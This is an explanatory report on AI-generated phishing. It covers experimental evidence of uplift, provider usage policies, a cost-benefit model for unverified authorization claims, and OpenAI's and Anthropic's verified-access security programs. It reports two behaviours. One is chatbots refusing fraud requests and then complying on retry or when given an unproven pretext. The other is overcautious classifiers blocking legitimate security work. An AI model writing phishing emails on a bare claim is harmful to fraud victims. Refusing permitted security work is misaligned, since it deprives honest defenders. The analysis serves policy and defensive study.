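The survey recorded what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do, so it cannot predict click rates. Participants knew that every message was fake, and the survey included no genuine emails. Nearly a third said they would open a link in a message that mentioned only their employer, whereas about 6% of the comparable staff in Braunschweig clicked on a generic email.

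The participants' answers are more useful for comparing messages, since whatever inflates a person's answer to one email probably inflates their answers to the others. But people who know that an email is fake may judge how well it is written rather than whether they would believe it. Participants also supplied the details themselves, so the information was current and mostly correct. A criminal who relies on web searches will make more mistakes and will probably gain less from the same amount of detail.

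Surveys remain common because the alternative is to deceive people about their own colleagues and projects. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which covers emails based on social media posts, likewise compares how suspicious people find AI-written and real phishing emails, and cites the ethical problems of sending the emails to targets.

### Which parts of a request give a criminal the most help

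A request to a model may be for a single email, a thousand individual ones or an agent that talks to people on the phone. This table ranks six parts of a request from most uplift to least:

| Part of the request | What a model contributes | Basis for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | Replaces hours or days of work per victim | Judgement, with support from small experiments |
| Personalization for many people | Cheap research and writing, and more clicks | Measurement |
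| Cloned voice | Imitates a person the victim knows | Judgement |
| Sending and credential capture | Saves some technical work | Judgement |
| Translation | Provides fluency in a foreign language | Judgement |
| Generic text | Saves a few minutes | Measurement |

Field experiments support putting personalization well above generic text. The other positions are more debatable, especially that of cloned voices.

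Live conversation comes first because it replaces the labor of winning a victim's trust, which may take a criminal weeks of talking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigates romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online and then persuade them to make fake investments. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust through text messages.

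Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work by having 22 volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the humans persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores.

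The conversation alone may not explain the difference in success, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. They may also have been less attentive than the AI, which received roughly three-quarters of the volunteers' messages. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can keep a stranger's trust for a week, which matters most for uplift. Criminals may save less money than it seems, since insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labor still cost less than paying for a model.

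AI can also hold such conversations by phone. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI callers with personalized scripts got sensitive information from about half of the people they spoke to. A third of people gave it away despite a clear warning. Chen and colleagues give no corresponding figure for human callers, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to AI.

People cannot rely on voice alone to recognize a caller who uses synthetic speech. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls, half with synthetic voices and half with human speakers reading the same scripts. The listeners classified only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. Most mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

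However, the researchers did not ask whether anyone would have done what the caller wanted. They also used stock voices, not imitations of particular people. Scammers can already make calls in their own voices, so the main advantage of a stock synthetic voice is that it costs less than an employee. A cloned voice lets a scammer sound like the victim's boss or child, which is hard to do otherwise. None of these experiments measured how many more people a clone would deceive. Cloning ranks below personalization here because each clone needs a recording of the right person and a believable reason for the call, which makes it harder to use on thousands of people, though it could well rank first for a single large theft.

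Ranking translation low is also a judgement, because none of these experiments tested its effect. A model lets a criminal who knows no German write it fluently, but ordinary translation services do nearly the same for a short email. The model's advantage is probably greater in a long conversation, where tone matters and mistakes add up.

Language models improve generic phishing messages the least. In Braunschweig, the survey invitation written by GPT-4o did no better than the password notice written by people. Czybik and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bethany and colleagues on about 9,100 people at a university. AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organization worked about as well as those written by humans. A poor writer can save some effort by using a model, but can also do so by copying a phishing email that has already worked.

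Once someone clicks, the criminal usually still needs a convincing website. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The click rates in this section therefore measure a step that comes before any harm. A thief needs a fake login page and a way to send the emails, but both are cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that web domains cost about a cent per email, and a former worker at a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. A model that writes code could still help a thief imitate a particular employer's login page, so website building ranks above translation. A security team seldom needs such help, because its simulation platform already does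 this work.

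## How a model should answer an unverified claim of authorization

Anyone who asks a model for Sam's payroll email can add that Sam's employer has approved a test. The claim takes five seconds to type, and the model cannot check it. The provider has to decide in advance how much weight the model should give the claim, and does so partly through written rules and partly through training.

### What the written rules allow

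OpenAI and Anthropic both ban phishing in terms broad enough to cover simulations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". A simulation deceives its readers by design and usually impersonates someone. OpenAI may grant particular partners an exception after reviewing their identity, plans and precautions. Its one example is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Such exceptions would suit a large simulation vendor better than a hospital's two-person security team. None of the changes in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns fraud or security testing.

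OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* has more useful wording. This guidance, for a product that carries out tasks on websites, forbids phishing and also forbids impersonating people or organizations "without consent or legal right". Sam's employer can consent to an imitation of its own human resources department, so permission makes a difference under this wording.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats permission differently in different sections. The current version has applied since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies. The section on computer systems forbids breaking in by technical attack or social engineering but exempts security testing that the system's owner has authorized. The section on fraud forbids generating content for phishing, social engineering and imitation websites, with no exemption. A simulated phishing email arguably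 falls under both. Anthropic probably means the fraud section to cover only real fraud, since a simulation defrauds nobody, but a security team has to infer this. Another section forbids impersonating real organizations to mislead people about where a message comes from, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction, and a simulation is disclosed only after the recipient clicks.

Anthropic is more specific in its notes on the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. It lists security awareness training as benign and phishing that delivers malicious software as prohibited. Red teaming is "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic intends to block on this model until it has better ways to limit such work to people it knows to be legitimate. Sam's email is best described as fraud or social engineering without malicious software, which these classifiers don't cover,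 though others may. The same email could therefore fall into any of several categories, depending partly on whether the person asking calls the job training, red teaming or neither.

Google has a similar rule. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company has policies against using its Gemini model to generate content for "deceptive or fraudulent activities like phishing". The developer of an open-weight model can put the same ban in its license, but someone who runs the model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close.

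These rules tell users what the provider forbids, but they give a model little help with a request whose purpose is uncertain. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first public document on how its models should behave, addresses that problem with an example. A user who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some common methods, although the user has proved nothing, and the non-ideal one is a refusal. This is an easy case because shoplifters already know the methods and a description of them isn't a theft. A finished phishing email, however, is most of what a phisher needs.

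Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that the proper answer to a request for a phishing email is "I can't help you with that." This rule would be simple to apply, but it would turn away every security team as well as the criminals.

### How chatbots have responded

In September 2025, Reuters published a test in which reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but they often wrote the email if the reporters claimed a good purpose, even without proof.

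Whether a chatbot refused also depended partly on chance. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one when given the same request in a new session a few minutes later. In another comparison, ChatGPT and Meta AI refused and later complied, while Claude and Gemini refused consistently. Erratic refusals are a poor safeguard because a criminal can ask again. An honest tester can too, but may reasonably take the refusal as the provider's answer and give up.

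Reuters then worked with Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who led the 101-person experiment in the previous section, to test whether the emails worked. They recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and told them they would receive several emails as part of a behavioral study. Reporters chose the nine most convincing of several dozen emails, which came from five of the chatbots (they left out Gemini because the number of volunteers was small). About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude.

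The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot measure uplift. Reuters reports the 11% alongside a figure from Proofpoint, the simulation vendor, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of the test emails they were sent in a year. The two numbers are hard to compare because Reuters seems to have counted people, each of whom received several emails, while Proofpoint counted emails. The test was also not designed to rank the chatbots, and all six have changed since. Google retrained Gemini as soon as Reuters reported its findings.

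Some of the people who ask for such help are criminals. Three former forced laborers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and write credible replies to victims. Anthropic said it had caught and banned scammers who were using Claude for phishing campaigns. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned romance scammers, among others. Some accounts in its report had posed as law firms and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

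Clearer rules would not solve the whole problem, because models do not follow their developers' rules perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such rules. Anthropic's models did best, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged only 84%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are long out of date. OpenAI has since published its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) as a way to measure how well models follow its behavior document.

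### Weighing the benefit against the harm

A simple inequality helps to explain when a model should accept a claim that it cannot check. It should help if

> qB > (1 − q)uH

Here q is the share of people making this kind of request who are honest, and B is the benefit of helping an honest requester. H is the harm that a dishonest requester does, and u is the uplift as a fraction of that harm. The left side is the expected benefit of helping, and the right side is the expected harm.

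Nobody has measured these quantities for phishing, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose 95% of requesters are honest and one successful fraud does 100 times as much harm as answering one honest requester does good (B = 1 and H = 100).

| Request | q | u | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Help |
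| Personalized message | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.5 | Refuse |
| Personalized message, after verification | 0.999 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.03 | Help |

The generic message has a low uplift because language models improve generic text least, as discussed in the previous section. The model should refuse to write the personalized message, even though 19 out of 20 requesters are honest. If the requester's authorization is verified, the model should write that same message.

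The rule is easier to apply as a ratio. The model should help if honest requesters outnumber dishonest ones by more than uH/B to one. That threshold is 5 to 1 for the generic message and 30 to 1 for the personalized one. At q = 0.95 the ratio is 19 to 1, so the model should help with the generic message but not the personalized one.

The ratio of honest testers to fraudsters also shows how much a bare claim of authorization is worth. Suppose that 90% of honest testers mention their authorization and 60% of fraudsters pretend to have it. Among people who make the claim, the ratio rises from 19:1 to 28.5:1, still just short of 30:1. Once fraudsters learn that the claim works, all of them will make it, and the ratio among claimants falls to about 17:1, so the claim counts slightly against the person making it. An identity check works better because it is hard to fake. If every honest tester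 passes and only one fraudster in 50 does, the ratio becomes 950:1, or a q of about 0.999.

Context that the requester does not control is better evidence of authorization than the requester's claim. If a simulation vendor builds a tool on a model and tells the model that only paying customers can use it, a fraudster has to get past the vendor first. The vendor's statement is useful only if the model provider knows who the vendor is, since anyone with a developer account can write the same thing.

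The inequality also explains why Anthropic's constitution is so strict about mass-casualty weapons. If H is a million times B, the model should refuse even when 999 in 1,000 requesters are honest and the uplift is only one percent. Phishing is far less dangerous, so the decision depends much more on q and u.

### What the inequality leaves out

The benefit to the security team should be adjusted in the same way as the harm. Uplift excludes whatever a criminal could have done without the model, but B, as written, includes the whole value of the simulation. A team that gets a refusal can use a stock template, so B should include only the advantage of the model's email over the template. That advantage may be very small for training, which does little in any case. It is larger for a team that needs to measure how its staff respond to a new kind of attack.

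The share of honest requesters, q, also depends on the provider's own policy. If one model starts writing personalized phishing emails for anyone who claims authorization, criminals will move to it and q will fall. A provider may loosen its rules based on an estimate of q from last year's users, but the looser rules then make that estimate too high. Refusing everyone can also lower q, because honest testers who have alternatives leave and the most persistent fraudsters remain.

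A security team may need ten phishing emails a quarter, while a criminal may want ten thousand in a day. Even if 95% of the people asking are honest, most of the emails could go to criminals. The provider can see how many emails each person requests, so it should be willing to write one for a stranger but much less willing to write the thousandth.

Finally, a good simulation benefits the employer, while a fraud harms someone who never agreed to take that risk. A provider may reasonably require the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin, particularly since it can only guess at both.

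### The cost of refusing honest users

The loss from a refusal is easy to overlook because it has no visible victim. With the illustrative numbers for a generic message, refusing 1,000 people would prevent 250 units of harm but lose 950 units of benefit.

Providers know that they turn away honest people. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its restrictions have caused friction for good-faith work. Anthropic deliberately gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so that they block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

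After Fable 5 came out, security professional Matt Suiche complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that even a request for secure code set off the model's safeguards. He thought they reacted to keywords. Anthropic describes secure coding as benign, so by its own account these blocks would be mistakes.

According to the news report *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to its weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This figure does not measure the share of legitimate security requests that the safeguards block, which would be more useful. If 3% of sessions were about security, the classifiers could interrupt all of them and still leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Campbell and colleagues measured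 something close to that block rate, 12.2%, but for models from 2024.

The acceptable rate of wrongful refusals depends on how well the safeguards identify dishonest requests. In the example of the 1,000 people who want a generic message, 950 are honest and 50 are not. A filter that wrongly blocks 12% of the honest people turns away 114 of them, which counts as 114 units of harm. If it also stops 80% of the fraudsters, it blocks 40 of them and prevents 200 units of harm. The filter is worth having even though about three-quarters of the people it blocks are honest.

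Now suppose the filter cannot distinguish the two groups and blocks 12% of each. It still loses 114 units of value, but it stops only six fraudsters and prevents 30 units of harm. A filter that uses only the text of a request for Sam's email is close to this case. The provider would do better to help everyone or, if the uplift is high enough, to refuse everyone who has not been verified.

Switching to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, makes a mistake less harmful because the user still gets an answer. This makes sense for tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as finding an obscure flaw in software. It would do little to prevent phishing, since small open-weight models wrote the personalized emails that worked in Braunschweig.

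But a provider has a commercial reason to overestimate q. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. If the provider's estimate is too high, others bear most of the harm.

### Answers between refusal and full help

The inequality assumes that the model either helps fully or refuses, but the model can also give a limited answer that keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the uplift. With q = 0.95, full help with a personalized message has a net value of 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, and a refusal has a value of zero. If a limited answer gives an honest tester 80% of the benefit and has an uplift of only 0.05, its net value is 0.76 − 0.25 = 0.51, which is higher than either.

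There are several ways to limit an answer. The model can invent a brand instead of imitating a real one, put an inert placeholder where the link would go, add notes on the warning signs, leave out named targets, or refer the user to a verified route. Their value varies with the request:

| Limit | Generic training example | Message imitating a named bank | Message to a named employee |
|---|---|---|---|
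| Invented brand | Costs the trainer nothing | Removes the bank's credibility until someone types its name in | Irrelevant if the message comes from the employer |
| Placeholder link | Costs nothing | Delays a thief by seconds | Delays a thief by seconds |
| Notes on warning signs | Provide most of the lesson | Help with the debriefing | Help with the debriefing |
| No named target | Changes nothing | Changes little, as these messages usually go to many people | Removes most of the uplift |
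| Referral to a verified route | Unnecessary | Useful, but the bank has still not agreed | Useful if the tester really needs a personal message |

For the training example, suppose that a trainer wants a slide showing what phishing looks like. The model could write this:

> Your Larkfield Parcels delivery is on hold. Pay the £1.45 redelivery fee at (link) by 6 p.m. today or we will return it.

The model could then point out that the message does not name the recipient or the sender of the parcel, that the fee is small enough to pay without thinking, and that the deadline discourages checking. The trainer needs these notes. The two-sentence message would be little help to a thief because it resembles texts already on millions of phones, so the model should help whether or not the person mentions authorization.

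The message imitating a bank is a harder case because an employer can agree to have its own staff tested but cannot agree on the bank's behalf. The share of honest requesters is probably lower too, since many thieves want to write to a bank's customers. At q = 0.85 and u = 0.05, the expected benefit is 0.85 and the expected harm is 0.75, a difference too small to rely on when all the numbers are guesses. A sensible default is to write the message for an invented bank and explain why.

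For the message to Sam, the model can write a payroll email suitable for any employee, with a blank for the name. It should decline to look up Sam's manager, projects and colleagues for a requester it cannot identify. The name hardly matters, since any mail program can insert it, but mentioning a coworker and a shared project made a difference in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

### Whether the limits are worth having

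Security teams may object that these limits make tests less realistic than they need to be. Criminals imitate real banks, and employees will ignore emails from an invented bank because they have no account there. Such a test would make the staff look safer than they are.

This criticism is fair for invented brands, although a team can avoid the problem by imitating its own organization, which can give permission. It is weaker for leaving out personal details. A team that wants to track its risk has to send the same email to many people, so a good template for the whole accounts department suits it better than a separate message for every accountant. Leaving out personal details most hinders a team imitating a determined attacker who has picked a single finance director, and that team has a strong case for verification.

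A placeholder does not affect realism at all, because the simulation platform supplies its own link.

The other objection is that a criminal can edit the limits away, which is true of placeholders and disclaimers. Meta AI left spaces for links in an email that offered older people a discount program, and after the researchers added a link, an 85-year-old retired doctor clicked on it. Grok's fake charity email came with a warning not to use it in the real world, but the warning did not make the email less usable. Notes on warning signs are just as easy to delete. They are still worth including because they help honest users, but a provider should not count them as a safeguard.

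An invented brand is nearly as easy to replace. A thief or a security team can type in a real bank's name in a few seconds, so requiring invented brands doesn't stop the thief or much inconvenience the team. The better reason for the requirement is that the provider has no permission to imitate the bank.

Leaving out personal details is different because putting them back takes work. If a criminal had to adapt a template by hand for 4,000 people, roughly the number in the Braunschweig experiment, at two minutes each, the job would take more than 130 hours, not counting research. A security team already has a staff directory and knows who works with whom. The limit therefore makes more work for an outsider than for an insider, and a provider that cannot tell them apart should look for limits with this effect.

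A criminal can avoid that work by giving the template to an open-weight model, which reduces the limit's value without eliminating it. Someone able to set one up probably did not need the template. The limit works mainly against people who use a commercial chatbot because it is easy, and nobody knows what share of fraudsters they are.

A criminal can also ask for the missing pieces one at a time, first for a template, then for a summary of Sam's web page, then for a version that mentions Sam's current project. Each request looks harmless on its own. The limit holds only if the model considers the conversation as a whole and the provider's monitoring can connect requests across separate sessions.

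The model should tell the user what it has left out and where to apply for more access. A bare refusal leaves an honest tester guessing whether to rephrase the request, switch to another product or give up. A referral gives the tester a next step, and a thief gains nothing from learning that an identity check exists. However, the referral has to be to a program that covers the request. The program described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adjusts only the company's cybersecurity safeguards and leaves its usage policy fully in force, so a separate fraud filter could still block Sam's payroll email even if the tester passes every check.

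## How verified-access programs admit professionals and what they unlock

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a program that loosens some safeguards for security professionals. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Both mainly serve people who look for software flaws and want a model that will write an exploit to prove a flaw is real. A security team that wants help with Sam's payroll email can also apply, but membership may do little for it because neither company mentions phishing in its list of approved work.

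### How OpenAI's program grew

OpenAI began the pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals who passed an automated identity check had fewer requests blocked, and a few organizations got more permissive models.

OpenAI has since released a series of models that it trained to refuse less security work:

| Date (2026) | Model | First offered to |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers |
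| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Members of a new upper tier, Daybreak Red |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A few Daybreak Red members with separate approval |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the first of these models and an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release widely.

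OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with two requests about a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. The first request is for a working exploit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for the vulnerable version. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a practice server to run it on. The second request is to use the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack. Nothing in the request proves that the user is authorized to attack that site, so OpenAI is relying on the checks it made when it admitted the user.

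In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members looser safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds the specialized models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates at all the leading companies at the time. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a small number of approved customers would get the model first.

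### Joining Daybreak

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains how companies apply. An administrator of the company's OpenAI account submits the application, which may have to describe the company's security work, what it wants to do with the models and which account it will use. Persona, an identity-verification firm, may then email the company's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and a large contract does not guarantee admission.

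An individual must be at least 18 and pass an identity check. OpenAI also checks that the person has an eligible plan, has turned on its Advanced Account Security, and uses hardware security keys (small devices that prove who is logging in).

After approval, an administrator must still turn on Daybreak for specific employees or a specific API project (an API lets other software use the model). In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users must then turn it on themselves, since it is off by default. Companies with Daybreak Red must also require employees to log in through the company's own system, known as single sign-on. By default, the GPT-6 Cyber API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

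The terms put considerable risk on the customer. Under the August 2026 version, members must report any important change to their application information and any suspected misuse of their accounts, and they may not share access with outsiders. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone breaks the terms using a member's credentials and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the member must cover the cost, and the usual limits on the member's liability don't apply. Government bodies are exempt from this rule where the law forbids them to accept it.

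OpenAI also monitors how members use the models. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests. Daybreak does not include this by default, and OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict zero data retention for its more permissive models, because misuse is harder to see without those records.

### What each Daybreak tier changes

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model released before August, Daybreak Blue removed OpenAI's filters but left the model's own refusals in place.

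OpenAI tested how much difference this makes to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. One request was for a tool that decrypts the cookies Chrome stores on a Mac, which can let a thief into the owner's accounts without a password. Of the four setups, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

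The test shows that passing an identity check may not be enough to get an answer. The model might still refuse a phishing team's request after it gets past the filters. The test left out the routine defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

Daybreak Blue also does less on newer models. This was the position in late November, according to OpenAI:

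| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | No change, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No change | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

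Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a freelance tester gets no benefit on the newest general models. The August announcement had offered both tiers to approved individuals. One likely reason for the change is that Astra proved unexpectedly dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed Astra's release because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

### Anthropic's three tiers

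Anthropic's program had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic now has three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
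| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and adversary emulation means copying the methods of a known group of attackers. Every tier covers recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Claude Fable, whose classifiers the previous section described.

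Access is much wider than in April, when only about 40 organizations had it. An individual researcher with a paid plan can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, whereas OpenAI no longer gives individuals access to its newest models.

All applicants describe their security work and prove who they are. An individual needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The other requirements depend on the tier.

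For Defense Access, an organization only has to declare that it protects its accounts. It must use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and replace its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must also resist phishing, as hardware keys do, and the organization can no longer use long-lived API keys.

Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant authentication. The organization must also declare that members use company accounts on company-controlled devices, that it restricts outgoing network traffic, and that it runs background checks. These conditions mainly defend against stolen accounts and rogue employees. They would not stop a dishonest company, which could make a false declaration.

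The evidence for Red Team Access is harder to fake. An in-house team needs all of these:

- proof that the organization takes security seriously, such as an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 audit report, or a program that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year
- the team's name, leader and approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance
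- a recognized certificate in offensive security, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted report of an earlier test

A testing firm can qualify by holding an accreditation such as CREST, being a full member of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or having a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, have public information about its services, and show recent evidence of work for a client. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government.

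Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data, and Anthropic staff can review requests that its automated systems flag. This is awkward for personalized phishing, because if a security team asks for an email that mentions an employee's manager and current project, Anthropic keeps those details. Organizations that already have an exemption from retention for certain Claude models can keep that exemption for internal work.

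Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. Rejected applicants keep ordinary access and may reapply after seven days.

Companies that buy Claude through Google, Microsoft or Amazon link their cloud accounts and apply to Anthropic through the same program. Amazon's Bedrock service is open to few members, however, because it does not yet support human review of flagged requests. OpenAI also makes its own decision about customers who use Daybreak through Amazon. A security team therefore cannot avoid either company's checks by going through a cloud provider.

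### Rules for serving clients

Ordinary membership in both programs covers only an organization's own security work. OpenAI's onboarding guide says security services sold to others do not count as internal. A firm that tests clients' staff therefore needs more than a Daybreak membership, even if every client has agreed.

OpenAI sends such firms to a partner program with two options. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into software that allows only certain tasks and returns selected output. The partner applies, discusses its plans with OpenAI, builds the product with help from OpenAI's engineers and launches it. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* describes one such arrangement, in which clients of the security company Darktrace benefit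 from the models' work without using them directly.

Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, and the firm must first qualify for internal use. It sorts applications into three types:

| Type | What the client can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
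| Unconstrained product | Give the model instructions, for example | Not yet open |

The firm has to explain how the service works, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. A decision takes about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval breaks the terms and can lose its membership.

Both companies limit what clients can do for the same reason. They have checked the firm but not its clients, and a client who can type instructions to the model is effectively another user with loosened safeguards. This limit makes sense for exploits but is harder to apply to phishing, because an email is useful only once it leaves the vendor's hands.

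### Where phishing content stands

OpenAI's August terms define "cyber abuse" to include social engineering and credential theft. They exempt authorized security testing as long as it does not enable real-world harm, attack live systems without authorization or give actionable help for abuse. The payroll email fits this exemption fairly well, since Sam's employer has approved the test and nobody keeps the passwords. But a strict reader could object that a finished phishing email is actionable help to anyone who gets hold of it.

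OpenAI's current help page defines cyber abuse more briefly, as compromising an information system. This includes dual-use activity that is malicious, lacks proper authorization, or exceeds its authorization. The page does not mention social engineering or phishing. Sam's email does not compromise a system, so it does not seem to be abuse under this definition either.

However, a simulation that falls outside the definition of abuse can still break the rules. Members must also follow OpenAI's general usage policies, which ban deceit and impersonation, and the exemption for testing applies only to cyber abuse. The approved work is also quite different from phishing simulation. OpenAI recommends Blue for tasks such as code review and malware analysis, and Red for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. An authorized assessment could include a phishing test, but OpenAI does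 not say so. In May it said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft even for trusted users, and a filter could easily misclassify a simulated login page as credential theft.

The government version of the program is stricter. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported on OpenAI's plan, published on 30 April, to admit public bodies at every level. The August terms forbid them to use this access for phishing, with no exception for tests. The ban is listed with sabotage and malware deployment, so OpenAI probably had real attacks in mind, but a city that wants to test its own clerks should still get written permission first. OpenAI describes the list as consistent with its usage policies, which suggests that it considers phishing forbidden to other customers too. Government contractors cannot use this version for general corporate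 security, which would rule out testing their own staff.

Anthropic's program rules mention phishing only as something that members' login systems must resist. The general usage policy's ban on phishing content still applies. Activities banned in every tier, such as extortion and election interference, do not include phishing, but that omission is not permission. There is a sensible argument that Red Team Access permits phishing, since it covers red teaming and adversary emulation, and a faithful imitation of the many attackers who start with a phishing email would include one. Anthropic has not endorsed this argument.

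It is unclear, then, whether either company allows commercial customers to run phishing simulations. Applicants should describe the phishing work explicitly and ask for a written answer, because an approval for "security testing" would leave it unclear whether phishing is included. The companies could resolve this by adding a sentence to their rules on whether members may write simulated phishing messages for staff whose employer has agreed.

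### An in-house team of four

Suppose Sam's employer has a four-person security team, and one member runs a phishing simulation every quarter. The team's security program is certified, and its leader is a certified tester.

The company's administrator applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue and completes the business check. If OpenAI approves, the administrator switches Blue on for these four employees. GPT-6 Sol then refuses them less often on tasks such as analyzing malware. Blue doesn't change how GPT-6.2 Sol behaves, and the team still doesn't know whether it may ask either model for a phishing email. The team could ask its OpenAI account representative about Red, but a quarterly staff test falls well short of the advanced security work that tier is for.

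The team would probably qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access, though that does not cover red teaming. It can apply on the Team plan, one of the cheaper business options, and may get an answer in two days. Access on this plan extends to every user in the account, so the four should have their own account.

Red Team Access is closer to what the team needs, and the team already has most of the evidence to apply. It would have to move to an Enterprise or API account, meet the stricter security conditions and confirm that someone with authority approves every test in advance. The application's weak point is that Anthropic intends the tier for teams whose core work is offensive security. If Anthropic isn't ready to approve Red Team Access, it will give the team Defense Access while it reviews the rest of the application.

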